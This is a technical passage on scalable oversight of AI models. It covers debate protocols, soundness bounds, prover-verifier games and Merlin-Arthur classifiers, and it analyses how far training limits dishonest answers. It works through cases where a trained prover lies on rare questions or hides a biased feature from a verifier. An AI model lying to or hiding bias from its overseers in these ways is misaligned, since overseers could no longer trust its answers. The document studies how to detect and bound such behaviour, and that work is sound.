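Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety, because a dishonest Alice can't earn much even without it. Suppose Alice's average reward after training is u, and the trained Bob is within α of his best reply. By soundness, the share of questions she answers dishonestly, γ, is at most 1 − uρ^(d+1) + (η + α)ρ^(d+1), even if no stable breakdowns exist. If Alice earns 95% of 1/ρ^(d+1) and the last term is 2%, she answers at most 7% of the questions dishonestly. If she earns close to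 zero, trainers know that something has gone wrong, but not whether she is dishonest or her honest arguments are too fragile.

We don't know whether most important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that a claim has a stable argument, in the 2025 sense, when enough independent pieces of evidence support each of the judge's answers. They take a majority vote over the evidence, an idea von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Neither the debaters nor the judge can check independence through the protocol, so trainers have to establish it some other way. If ten studies all used the same faulty dataset, a vote among them would make the argument look stable without making it more reliable. Training that relies on such votes therefore needs independent evidence to be safe as well as useful.

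Evidence that Alice can't evaluate doesn't help either. Irving points out that mathematicians can rewrite a problem in a highly redundant algebraic form, which always supplies plenty of independent evidence. But Alice has to know the answers to the rewritten subclaims too, and in general she won't.

Pfau proposed a test case in which the debaters can see a textbook proof, the judge can't, and the debaters argue about whether the proof uses a certain theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct. An honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau finds it unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

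Barnes concluded that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments, where an honest argument is also long and fragile. She argued that a judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw, so the hard part is rewarding honest arguments. She called the paper's title a bit misleading for this reason, and Irving agreed with her comment. She thinks the honest debaters in her own experiments might have won with more stable arguments that drew on independent lines of evidence.

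### An average over questions

The 5% limit is an average over the pool, and the rules may not reward honesty on every question in it. In the example of the ten ranges, Bob gives each range a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. Each range either contains it or doesn't, so his estimates are wrong in each debate and right only on average over many. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the payoff on one question as imperfectly correlated with correctness.

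Suppose the pool contains a million numbers like the 617-digit one, and Alice knows the factors of one of them. She can claim that this number is prime and gain reward because Bob doesn't know its factors. If she gains 0.9, her average reward rises by less than a millionth, which is within the error η that the theorem allows with five splits. The limit still holds, although lying is her best policy on that question.

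Bob's good replies also depend on Alice's policy, because the proof builds his estimates by testing them against that policy. If further training changes her policy, estimates that previously kept her reward small may no longer do so.

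## Debate with a guarantee on every question, and a matching lower bound

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is Alice's best policy on every question for which she has a stable argument, not only on average. Bob works out which parts of Alice's argument matter most and pursues one of them at random, instead of estimating probabilities. If her answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where ρ is the stability factor and d is the number of splits. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

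### How the protocol works

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining the answers to subclaims, such as a majority vote, and the trainers set a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. She splits her claim into q subclaims and answers all of them. If her answers, combined under the rule, don't give her answer to the claim, she loses.
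3. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to mistakes in those answers. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with higher probabilities for the ones that matter more. The debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the claim.
5. After d splits, the judge answers the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Suppose Alice defends the earlier claim, which needs a majority of twelve studies, by saying that eight support it. If the claim is false, at most six do, so at least two of her eight don't. Bob can pick one of the eight at random, without reading any of the studies, and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one that doesn't support the claim. If Alice says that only seven studies support the claim, his chance could be as low as 1 in 7, and with ρ set at 4 she loses at step 3 even if all seven do support it.

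The judge must also be able to see that the combining rule suits the claim. Li and colleagues let the rule reject a breakdown that is hard to verify, and the debater who proposed that breakdown then loses.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The number Bob calculates is the claim's *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. A set of subclaims is *sensitive* if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her answer to the claim. In a proof that needs all of its twelve steps, each step alone is a sensitive set. When Alice says that eight of twelve studies support a finding, any two of the eight form a sensitive set.

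There are two ways to calculate the sensitivity:

- Put weights on the sensitive sets and make the total as large as possible, without letting the sets that contain any one subclaim weigh more than 1 together. The proof has twelve one-step sets that can each weigh 1, so its total is 12. The eight studies form four separate pairs that can each weigh 1, so the total is 4.
- Put weights on the subclaims and make the total as small as possible, while every sensitive set still contains a weight of at least 1. Each step of the proof needs a weight of 1, which again gives 12. Each of the eight studies needs only 1/2, which gives 4.

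*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) calls the first total a packing number and the second a hitting number. They are the optimal values of two dual linear programs, so they are always equal. Bob solves the second program and divides each weight by the total to get his probabilities.

The weights need not be equal. Suppose the claim also requires the trial records to be genuine. The records then get a weight of 1, the eight studies still get 1/2 each, and the total is 5. Bob draws the records 20% of the time and each study 10% of the time, so he has a 20% chance of finding the flaw whether the records are fake or two studies are false. If he drew all nine with equal probability, he would find fake records only about 11% of the time.

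Sensitivity also depends on Alice's answers. If she says that a twelve-step proof fails at step 7 and only there, her answer is wrong only if step 7 is sound. The sensitivity is then 1, and Bob draws step 7 every time.

Fractional block sensitivity equals the stability factor ρ from prover-estimator debate, a connection that Brown-Cohen and colleagues also discuss. Take the best weights on the sensitive sets, multiply each by a small number ε, and let the result be the probability that all the answers in that set are wrong together. Each subclaim then has at most an ε chance of being wrong, but the claim fails with probability ε times the total weight. No other arrangement of errors makes the claim fail more often, and the stability factor measures that worst case. Fractional block sensitivity is also closely tied to randomised certificate complexity, which *Rational degree is polynomially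 related to degree* (2026) defines using the expected number of queries a randomised verifier must make.

### The proof that Alice can lose

Li and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 holds for every question and every policy that Alice might use. Its proof follows a wrong answer down through the splits:

1. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong. Her answers to the subclaims combine to give it, and if they were all right they would combine to give the right answer. At least one of them is therefore wrong.
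2. If she corrected all of her wrong answers, her answer to the claim would change. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive set.
3. Bob's weights put at least 1 on every sensitive set, and they total at most ρ because Alice passed the check. He therefore draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. Alice now has to defend that wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. After d splits, she is still defending a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, unless she has already lost by failing a check. The judge then rules against her.

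Alice wins every time, whatever Bob does, if her answer is right, she can answer every subclaim correctly, and each of her breakdowns has a sensitivity of at most ρ.

With ρ = 4 and five splits, a wrong answer loses at least 1 time in 1,024. If each split has twelve subclaims, the argument has 248,832 final subclaims, but it is as easy to check as a 1,024-step proof from which Bob picks one step at random.

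### The limit for a pool and for a single question

Li and colleagues do not give a limit on the dishonest fraction, but the general inequality supplies one. If winning pays 1 and losing pays 0, an honest Alice earns 1 and a dishonest Alice earns at most 1 − 1/ρ^d against Bob's prescribed draws. The payoff gap is 1/ρ^d, and if neither player's shortfall exceeds α,

γ ≤ 2αρ^d

With ρ = 4 and five splits, a 5% limit requires each player's shortfall to be at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. This is ten times what the prover-estimator theorem allows for the same limit. The larger payoff gap accounts for a factor of 4, and dropping the allowances for Bob's limited computing power and for questions without stable arguments accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5.

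Bob's part is also mechanical, so if the combining rule is simple, trainers can run his check and draw as an ordinary program. Bob then has no training shortfall, which halves the limit to αρ^d. The program can be slow when there are many subclaims, because q subclaims can have up to 2^q − 1 sensitive sets, but symmetric rules such as majority votes have a simple formula.

The general inequality also applies to a pool of one question. If α₁ and α₂ are the players' shortfalls on that question, Alice's probability of answering it dishonestly is at most (α₁ + α₂)ρ^d. So if she always gives the same answer and the two shortfalls total less than 1/ρ^d, her answer is correct. With ρ = 4 and five splits, this threshold is about 0.00098.

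Prover-estimator debate has no such threshold. In the earlier example, Alice gains by claiming that a 617-digit number is prime when only she knows its factors. Under Li and colleagues' rules, that claim rests on ten ranges that must all be free of factors, so its sensitivity is 10 and, with ρ = 4, Alice loses at once. If she instead says the number is composite and names its factors, the judge can multiply them, and she wins.

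However, the threshold applies to Alice's shortfall on that particular question, while training controls her average shortfall. She can still lie on a rare question and barely change the average, but she now loses reward by doing so, and more training on that question would push her towards the truth.

### Questions without a stable argument

If Alice's only honest argument is too sensitive, these rules can reward lying. Suppose seven of the twelve studies support the finding, ρ is 4 and there is one split. An honest Alice says seven, her sensitivity is 7, and she loses every debate. If she falsely says that only five support it, it would take two mistakes among the other seven to overturn her answer, so her sensitivity is 3.5 and she passes the check. Bob then draws one of those seven at random. She has misreported two of them, so she loses 2 times in 7 and wins about 71% of debates.

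In prover-estimator debate, a good Bob keeps Alice's reward for a lie close to zero, on average over the pool, even when she has no stable argument. Here the judge sees too few final subclaims in a single debate to do the same. If a share δ of the pool consists of questions like this one, Alice may answer all of them dishonestly, and the limit becomes

γ ≤ δ + 2αρ^d

This assumes that each player can use a different policy on those questions than on the rest. Because the guarantee holds for each question separately, those questions don't loosen the limit on the others.

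Trainers can reduce δ by raising ρ. Setting ρ at 7 would let the honest Alice win, but with five splits it would reduce the guaranteed payoff gap from 1/1,024 to 1/16,807.

### Repeating the debate

Trainers can widen the gap by running the debate many times on the same question and letting Alice win only if she wins every run. This doesn't lower an honest Alice's chance of winning, but a dishonest Alice wins all n runs with probability at most (1 − 1/ρ^d)^n, because the theorem applies to each run regardless of earlier results.

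This table uses the twelve-study example, assuming that all five splits are majority votes with the same level of support and that Bob draws with the weights for that level.

| Studies that Alice says support the claim | Sensitivity | A lie loses one run at least | Runs for a 99% chance of catching a lie | Shortfall for a 5% limit with one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 2 | 1 time in 32 | 146 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
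| 10 of 12 | 2.5 | 1 time in 98 | 448 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8 of 12 | 4 | 1 time in 1,024 | 4,714 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 of 12 | 7 | 1 time in 16,807 | 77,400 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

With 99% detection, the gap is 0.99 and the limit on the dishonest fraction is about 2α, so a shortfall of 0.025 is enough for a 5% limit. In the third row, repetition therefore raises the permitted shortfall about a thousandfold, but it takes up to 4,714 judgements per question instead of one. That is about a fiftieth of the judgements needed to check all 248,832 final subclaims. If every subclaim had to be true, the sensitivity of each split would be 12 and 99% detection would take more than a million runs, so checking every subclaim would take fewer judgements.

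These figures assume a judge who never errs. If the judge flips 1% of verdicts at random, an honest Alice has almost no chance of winning 4,714 runs in a row. Trainers would instead have to compare her loss rate with the 1% expected from noise. By a standard approximation, telling an honest Alice from a dishonest one with 99% confidence would take about 245,000 runs.

Systematic errors are worse, and more runs don't help. Suppose that in 1 run in 1,000, Bob's draws lead to a final subclaim that the judge reliably gets wrong. An honest Alice then loses slightly more often than the theorem guarantees a dishonest one will, so the guaranteed gap between them disappears. The honest Alice would win all 4,714 runs less than 1% of the time.

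### The lower bound

In both protocols, each split shrinks the payoff gap by a factor of ρ. Li and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if the only way to learn what the judge thinks about a question is to ask.

The proof makes the checker's task as easy as possible. It merges the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker who sees the whole argument instead of one branch, can talk to Alice, and can choose each question based on earlier answers. The only restriction is that the checker can consult human judgement at most m times. The proof starts from a case where Alice's answer is correct and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ.

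1. The checker has some probability of consulting human judgement on each final subclaim. These probabilities add up to at most m.
2. The sensitivity of the whole argument is at least ρ^d, because the sensitivities of successive splits multiply. There are therefore weights on the sensitive sets of final subclaims that total at least ρ^d, with no subclaim covered by more than 1. If someone drew a set at random in proportion to these weights, each final subclaim would be in it with probability at most 1/ρ^d.
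3. On average, the checker therefore makes at most m/ρ^d consultations inside the drawn set. At least one sensitive set has no more than this average.
4. Now imagine a second judge who gives the opposite answer to every subclaim in that set and agrees with the first judge on everything else. Alice's answer is false under the second judge. If she says exactly what she said before, the checker sees a difference only if it asks about something in the set, which has a probability of at most m/ρ^d.

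The checker's probability of accepting Alice's answer therefore differs by at most m/ρ^d between the two cases. A checker with an error rate of at most ε accepts the true answer with probability at least 1 − ε and the false one with probability at most ε. These differ by at least 1 − 2ε, so

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d

With ρ = 4, five splits and a 1% error rate, any checker needs at least 1,004 consultations. Repeating Li and colleagues' debate takes 4,714, so a better protocol could reduce the number by at most a factor of about five.

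The proof also limits the payoff gap. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and depend on m consultations, step 4 means that a lie can earn Alice within m/ρ^d of what the same words would earn if they were true. A single run of Li and colleagues' debate uses one consultation and guarantees a gap of 1/ρ^d, the maximum for m = 1. In this model, the loss with depth therefore comes from the problem itself, and a better proof can't remove it.

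The bound counts Bob's consultations as well as the judge's. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could settle the same arguments with one query to the judge, but the debaters would have to work through all q^d final subclaims. Trainers can shift consultations from people to models that imitate them, but the total can't fall below the bound. If those models are accurate and cheap to run, a thousand consultations may cost very little.

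### Which assumptions would have to go

The first assumption is that no two final subclaims require asking the judge the same question. Without it, the bound can fail completely. If a claim rests on ten subclaims and each depends only on whether the same dataset is sound, a checker who sees the whole argument can settle all ten by consulting the judge once. Real arguments reuse premises, so the number of consultations they require may be well below ρ^d. The bound also applies only to the argument Alice presents, and there might be a less sensitive argument for the same claim.

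Removing the second debater doesn't avoid the need for many judge answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) checks a single prover by sampling. Its verifier needs a number of answers proportional to 1/ε when the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a share ε of the judge's answers change. Li and colleagues point out that ε-robustness implies a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. An argument with five splits and ρ = 4 has a sensitivity of at least 1,024, so it can be robust to changes in at most about 1 answer in 1,024, and checking it by sampling again takes roughly a thousand answers.

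*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the verifier's other work by restoring the prover to a saved state between questions, so that it can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. In a test with a digit classifier as the judge, the verifier needed a median of about 76 classifier answers, even for a computation that used 67 million. The number stayed this low because the computations were designed to be robust.

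Sampling also works only if Alice can't predict the sample. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) proves that robustness is not enough when the prover publishes a proof that anyone can check without questioning the prover. If the verifier consults the judge on far fewer questions than the computation does, its chance of accepting a false proof can't be negligible. In Li and colleagues' debate, Bob draws a subclaim only after Alice has answered them all.

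The other assumption is that human judgement is a black box. The second judge in the lower bound may give any pattern of answers, but real judges' answers tend to be related. Someone who rejects a study because its sample is too small will probably reject similar studies, so a checker that used these patterns could rule out many of the judges the proof allows. Li and colleagues doubt that the classical methods, which analyse the inner workings of a computation, can apply to people, since nobody can "read the code" behind a person's judgement. They leave open whether a weaker relaxation would help.

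Chen and colleagues make a strong assumption about the judge, that its answers follow a polynomial of low degree over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements). They show that the verifier then needs only one answer from the judge, however fragile the arguments are.

1. The prover commits to two polynomials. G encodes every question that the computation asks the judge, and F encodes the claimed answers.
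2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation, run on those questions and answers, ends in yes.
3. The verifier picks a random point u and asks for G(u) and F(u). The prover must also show that these values match the commitments.
4. The verifier asks the judge about G(u) and accepts if the answer is F(u).

Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. A single false answer in F therefore makes it disagree with the judge almost everywhere, so checking one random point is very likely to reveal the error. For a computation with a million steps, a judge of degree 1,000 and a field of 2^128 elements, a false F agrees with the judge at the random point with probability at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. The guarantee holds only against provers with realistic computing power, because it assumes that a cryptographic problem is hard to solve.

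The difficulty is that the verifier needs the value of the judge's polynomial at G(u), which is generally an arbitrary element of the field and not a real question. Chen and colleagues suggest a database as the judge, because a standard construction extends any table of yes-or-no entries to such a polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so a panel of people would have to answer every possible question before anyone could calculate it. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards judges that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate.

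## Single provers: bounds from acceptance and soundness rates

The limits for debate depend on training shortfalls, which compare a player with a best policy that nobody has seen. With one prover and a fixed verifier, trainers can instead use the share of answers the verifier accepts, which they can measure without knowing which answers are correct.

### Deriving the limit

Suppose a model answers each question in a pool and then tries to prove its answer to a verifier. The verifier's *soundness error*, s, is the highest probability with which it accepts a wrong answer, on any question and from any prover. The acceptance rate, v, is the share of the model's answers that it accepts. If the model answers a fraction γ of the questions wrongly, the verifier accepts at most all of the correct answers and at most a fraction s of the wrong ones. Therefore v ≤ (1 − γ) + γs, which rearranges to

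γ ≤ (1 − v)/(1 − s)

With v = 96% and s = 1%, at most 0.04/0.99 = 4.04% of the answers are wrong.

This bound is the general inequality for debate with only one player in training. If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, the model's shortfall is at most 1 − v. A prover that is wrong falls short of one that always passes by at least 1 − s. The verifier is a fixed program, so it adds no shortfall. The bound still holds if training went badly, but it would be loose because v would be low.

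The 4.04% includes answers that the verifier rejected. A user who discards those gets a much better guarantee. At most 1% of the wrong answers pass, which is 0.04% of all answers, so at most about 1 accepted answer in 2,400 is wrong. This bound depends on v as well as s, as the table shows for s = 1%.

| Acceptance rate | Limit on wrong answers, among all answers | Limit on wrong answers, among accepted answers |
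|---|---|---|
| 96% | 4.04% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, a model that is always wrong could have 1% of its answers accepted by luck. A soundness error of 1% therefore doesn't mean that an accepted answer is 99% likely to be right.

The verifier can reduce s by checking the same answer again with fresh random choices. Requiring an answer to pass two independent checks reduces s from 1% to 0.01%. Asking the model for a new answer after each rejection raises the chance of accepting a wrong one. With s at 1%, a model that is always wrong could get an answer accepted within 100 attempts up to 63% of the time.

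### Self-proving models

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this setting. The verifier is an efficient algorithm that people write for one task, and it questions the prover before it decides. On every input, some honest prover must be able to get the correct answer accepted every time, and the soundness error must be at most s even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

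A model is *β-self-proving* if the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β on questions drawn from a stated distribution. β is the model's average over that distribution, while soundness is a property of the verifier that holds for every question. Amit and colleagues note that a β-self-proving model is correct with probability at least β − s. For β = 96% and s = 1%, this bound allows up to 5% wrong answers instead of 4.04%, because their short argument assumes that wrong answers could be accepted on 1% of all questions, rather than on 1% of the wrongly answered ones.

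In one experiment, Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. One can prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 by showing that 6 divides both and that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so none can be larger than 6. A model that answered 3 could not give such a proof, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. A verifier that checks this arithmetic has s = 0, so the share of wrong answers is at most the share of answers it rejects.

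The paper proposes two ways to train such a model. In the first, the model learns to imitate transcripts of accepted exchanges. In the second, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it is rewarded when the verifier accepts. Neither affects the soundness guarantee, which depends only on the verifier. The drawback is that someone has to write a verifier for each task. People can do this for greatest common divisors, but there is no formal definition of a correct answer to "is this code change what the customer wanted?"

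### Soundness on average, and against familiar provers

Suppose the verifier's soundness error is 1% only on average. It might accept anything on 1% of the questions and never make a mistake on the rest. A model with an acceptance rate of 96% could then be wrong on all of that 1% and on the 4% that the verifier rejects, for a total of 5%. In general, the limit becomes

γ ≤ (1 − v) + s

where s is now the average over questions of the best prover's chance of getting a wrong answer accepted.

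Going from 4.04% to 5% is a small loss over all answers, but up to 1.04% of accepted answers may now be wrong, about 25 times as many as before. A user who asks one of the unprotected questions has no guarantee, because every wrong answer to it passes.

The limit also weakens if trainers measure s using particular provers. If they train an adversary to defend wrong answers and it succeeds 1% of the time, a better adversary might succeed more often. The model itself might become a better adversary, since its training rewards acceptance. The next table keeps v at 96% and varies the true soundness error.

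| True soundness error | Limit among all answers | Limit among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.04% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 8% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 40% | 37.5% |
| 96% | 100% | 100% |

A rough estimate of s is enough for the limit on all answers, which barely changes until the true error is large. But the limit on accepted answers grows about tenfold when s rises from 1% to 10%. A user who relies on acceptance therefore needs a much better estimate of s, which is harder to get because s depends on the best possible adversary.

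### Verifiers that learn

When nobody can write a verifier, trainers can try to learn one from examples. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives an algorithm that starts with a finite list of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. It discards every candidate that disagrees with the training examples and accepts a chain of reasoning only if all the remaining candidates do. This guarantees *soundness on every question*, because the perfect verifier always remains and never accepts faulty reasoning. The algorithm may reject valid reasoning, and the number of examples needed to make this rare grows in proportion to the length of the list, which is about a million for a verifier with 20 on-off settings.

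Neural networks don't come with such a list, so prover-verifier games train the verifier against a prover. Anil and colleagues prove that the order in which the players commit to their policies determines whether this training can work. Suppose that half of the images contain a blue plus sign and the prover commits first. The prover's loss is −log p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover's messages are useful, p might be 0.9 when there is a plus and 0.1 when there isn't, and the prover's average loss is 1.20. If the messages are useless, the verifier's best guess is 0.5 every time, and the prover's loss is 0.69. A prover that commits first therefore does best by revealing nothing, which the paper calls the "flood-the-zone" failure.

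Letting the verifier see the question before it chooses its policy fails for a different reason. The verifier can then choose "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right for that question, so neither side learns a way of checking proofs.

The equilibria are the same as the working protocols only if the verifier commits before the prover does and before seeing the question. A verifier with an imperfect protocol could then gain by switching to a perfect one, because the prover's best response would be to send correct proofs.

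Kirchner and colleagues prove the same equivalence for their game with a helpful and a sneaky prover. At a verifier-leading equilibrium, the verifier's loss is zero. If the verifier gave any wrong solution a positive score, the sneaky prover would switch to that solution, and the loss would no longer be zero. This argument needs a sneaky prover that finds every such solution. If it misses one, the verifier can have zero loss in training and still give a positive score to a wrong solution that another prover could use.

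Their game also lowers accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, the model trained to be both correct and checkable got about 60% right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid this by training a solver to get answers right and a separate translator to rewrite its solutions so that the verifier can check them. They prove that the verifier-leading equilibria are exactly those where the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects all wrong ones.

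At such an equilibrium, the acceptance rate equals the solver's accuracy and the limit on wrong answers is exact. In Kim and Lee's test on 1,024 problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. A perfect verifier would accept only that 56.9%, so users would get fewer answers but no wrong ones. A prover trained in the earlier way got only 22.3% right. Kim and Lee caution that this prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference. They did not test whether people find the translated solutions easier to check.

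### Average loss and worst-case loss

These equivalences assume that a perfect verifier exists. Hammond and Adam-Day allow errors and call a protocol *valid* if its completeness error and soundness error add up to less than 1. The completeness error is the highest probability that the verifier rejects a correct claim when the prover is honest. In a valid protocol, a correct claim is always more likely to be accepted than a false one, so the payoff gap is positive.

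They argue that once errors are possible, the equilibria in Anil and colleagues' game no longer match the valid protocols. In their four-question example, a valid protocol is not an equilibrium because its prover could fool the verifier more often by sending different messages. They also use the example to present an invalid protocol that is an equilibrium, but as printed it is not one, because the prover would do better by sending a different message on one question.

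A simpler example shows why minimising average loss can produce a bad verifier. Suppose that 99% of the claims in the pool are true and the verifier has a check that passes 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Both error rates are 0.3, so the check is valid. But a verifier that uses it is wrong 30% of the time, while one that accepts everything is wrong only 1% of the time. Minimising average error therefore leads the verifier to accept every claim, including the false ones.

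The protocol of Hammond and Adam-Day replaces the average with the worst case. The verifier minimises the sum of its highest error on any true claim and its highest error on any false claim. The prover tries to make the first error small and the second large. In the example, the sum is 0.6 with the check and 1 if the verifier accepts everything, so the verifier keeps checking. They prove in Theorem 8 that a pair of policies is valid if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium of this game with the verifier leading.

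Theorem 8 uses a much looser sense of "approximate" than the debate theorems do. The prover's tolerance is 1 minus the smallest total error that any valid protocol achieves. If the best protocol has a total error of 0.02, the prover may fall up to 0.98 short of its best response, so a protocol whose verifier accepts every true claim and 97% of false ones still counts as an approximate equilibrium. With s = 97% and v = 96%, the upper bound on the share of wrong answers is above 100%. To reduce s to 1%, the verifier would have to run that protocol 152 times on each answer and accept only if every run passed. Theorem 8 separates useful protocols from useless ones, but it doesn't show how good a trained protocol is.

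A finite training sample may also leave out the worst question. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that minimising the average error on a large enough sample also nearly minimises the worst-case error if two conditions hold. The worst error in the sample must be close to the worst error overall, and the policy with the lowest average error on the sample must also do nearly as well as possible on the sample's hardest question. They say that these conditions don't always hold. Alternatively, trainers can add an adversary that searches for the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier does worst. This game has the same equilibria, but the adversary must be able to produce any possible question, and someone has to know the right answers.

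Their experiments didn't use these worst-case methods. GPT-4o argued about whether Python programs met their specifications, and the smaller GPT-4o mini judged. GPT-4o mini had also inserted a subtle bug in each faulty program. Two protocols, one with a single prover and one with two provers that couldn't communicate, raised accuracy the most, by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. To estimate worst-case performance, the researchers ran each test item ten times and counted the items on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols did much better on this measure than the verifier alone. The measure covers only the provers produced by training, so it doesn't bound the soundness error against all possible provers.

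### Limits on the quality of evidence

A verifier can reach the right answer from features that are not evidence for it. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes images of boats and islands where sea and sky are equally common in both classes. A helpful prover, Merlin, could show the verifier, Arthur, a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, but the patches would be a private code rather than evidence about the images.

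To prevent this, a hostile prover called Morgana also sends Arthur patches to try to make him choose the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know who sent a patch and can answer "don't know". For example, if he accepts sea as proof of a boat, Morgana can fool him with a patch of sea from an image of an island.

The theorem limits how uninformative Merlin's evidence can be. Its *precision* is the probability that another image containing the same patch belongs to the same class. The completeness error, ε_c, is the highest rate, over the two classes, at which Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the correct class. The soundness error, ε_s, is the highest rate at which Morgana convinces him of the wrong one. For two equally common classes,

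precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s), where k = κ/r

Trainers can measure both errors on test images. The two numbers in k are harder to get:

- *The relative success rate, r,* compares Morgana with Merlin. Among images that contain any patch with which Merlin has convinced Arthur, it divides Morgana's success rate in the class where the patch is misleading by Merlin's success rate in the class where it is right, and takes the lower result for the two classes. If she succeeds half as often, r is 0.5, and the measured soundness error counts double.
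- *The asymmetric feature correlation, κ,* measures whether patches that are spread over many images in one class are concentrated in a few images in the other.

Morgana only needs to find the patches that Merlin finds, about as often as he does, which is a weaker requirement than soundness against every prover. The paper argues that r should be large if her algorithm is at least as powerful as his. If Morgana is perfect, a version of the theorem holds without r. Exhaustive search can provide a perfect Morgana for small tables of data, such as census records with 14 entries each, which have 3,432 possible sets of seven entries.

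The correction for κ is necessary because Morgana may rarely succeed even when the evidence is worthless. Suppose one class has six images with a different fish in each and one image with six fruits. The other class has six images with one fruit each and one image with all six fish. Arthur treats fish as proof of the first class and fruit as proof of the second. He is wrong only on the two images with six objects, so both errors are 1/7. But each fish appears once in each class, so the precision is only 50%. Here κ is 6 and r is 1, and the formula gives a lower limit of 36%. Setting κ to 1 would give a lower limit of 71%, which is above the true precision.

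For ε_c = 2% and ε_s = 1%, the formula gives these limits:

| k = κ/r | Precision is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 90 | 50% |

A random patch would have a precision of 50%, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful once k reaches about 90. Nobody can yet confirm that κ is small for a realistic dataset. κ can't exceed the number of possible patches in one image, but if any set of pixels counts as a patch, that number grows exponentially with the size of the image. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and r stay moderate. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the computed lower bound was always below the measured precision. It was close for large patches and much too low for very small ones.

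In another test, the researchers trained a classifier to accept only men from census data and penalised Merlin for showing Arthur the "sex" entry. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin hid the bias by showing education for men and working hours for women. When they required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing the "sex" entry. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide the entry again, but accuracy fell to 45% and the discrimination stopped. An auditor could use the same method on a company's hiring system, as long as the auditor's Morgana is as capable as the company's Merlin.

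### Paying the prover

In a *rational proof*, which Azar and Micali introduced in 2012, the prover tries to maximize its reward and is neither honest nor malicious. Hammond and Adam-Day write that the verifier sets this reward based on the exchange, and that the challenge is to design a reward that is highest for the correct answer.

The earlier example of counting primes shows how this can work without an opponent. The prover states how many of the numbers up to one million are prime. The verifier picks one of these numbers at random, checks whether it is prime, and rewards the prover by the Brier rule, treating the claimed share of primes as the forecast probability that the number is prime. The correct count, 78,498, earns the highest average reward, even though the verifier checks only one number.

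But a small error barely reduces the prover's reward. A claim of 78,500 is off by two in a million, and the average loss under the Brier rule is the square of that, or 4 × 10⁻¹², which would be too small to affect training. Work on rational proofs, including a 2014 paper by Guo and co-authors, therefore requires a *reward gap*, meaning that a prover loses a known amount of reward if it is wrong too often.

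Suppose the rules guarantee that on any question where the prover is wrong with probability μ or more, it loses at least δ. If its average shortfall over the pool is α, it can lose δ or more on at most a share α/δ of the questions. On the rest, it is wrong with probability below μ. Together these give

γ ≤ μ + α/δ

With μ = 1%, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.001, at most 3% of the answers are wrong.

This limit doesn't need a verifier that can recognise a wrong answer, but it again requires estimating how far the prover's average reward falls short of the best possible. Acceptance rates have a known maximum of 100%, but an honest prover's average reward in the prime-counting game depends on the true share of primes, which is the unknown answer. A trainer who sees only the rewards therefore can't tell how large the shortfall is.

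### When the verifier is a person

People make mistakes when checking, and a model that answers their questions can influence what they ask next. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) derives a soundness error for this case. In its main example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as "Lee's two sessions don't overlap", and checks one at random each round.

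Each check has a *false-pass bound*, q, the highest probability that a false claim passes it when the person makes no mistake. With 50 requirements and at least one conflict, q is 49/50. If the person carries out a check correctly with probability at least c, the bound becomes

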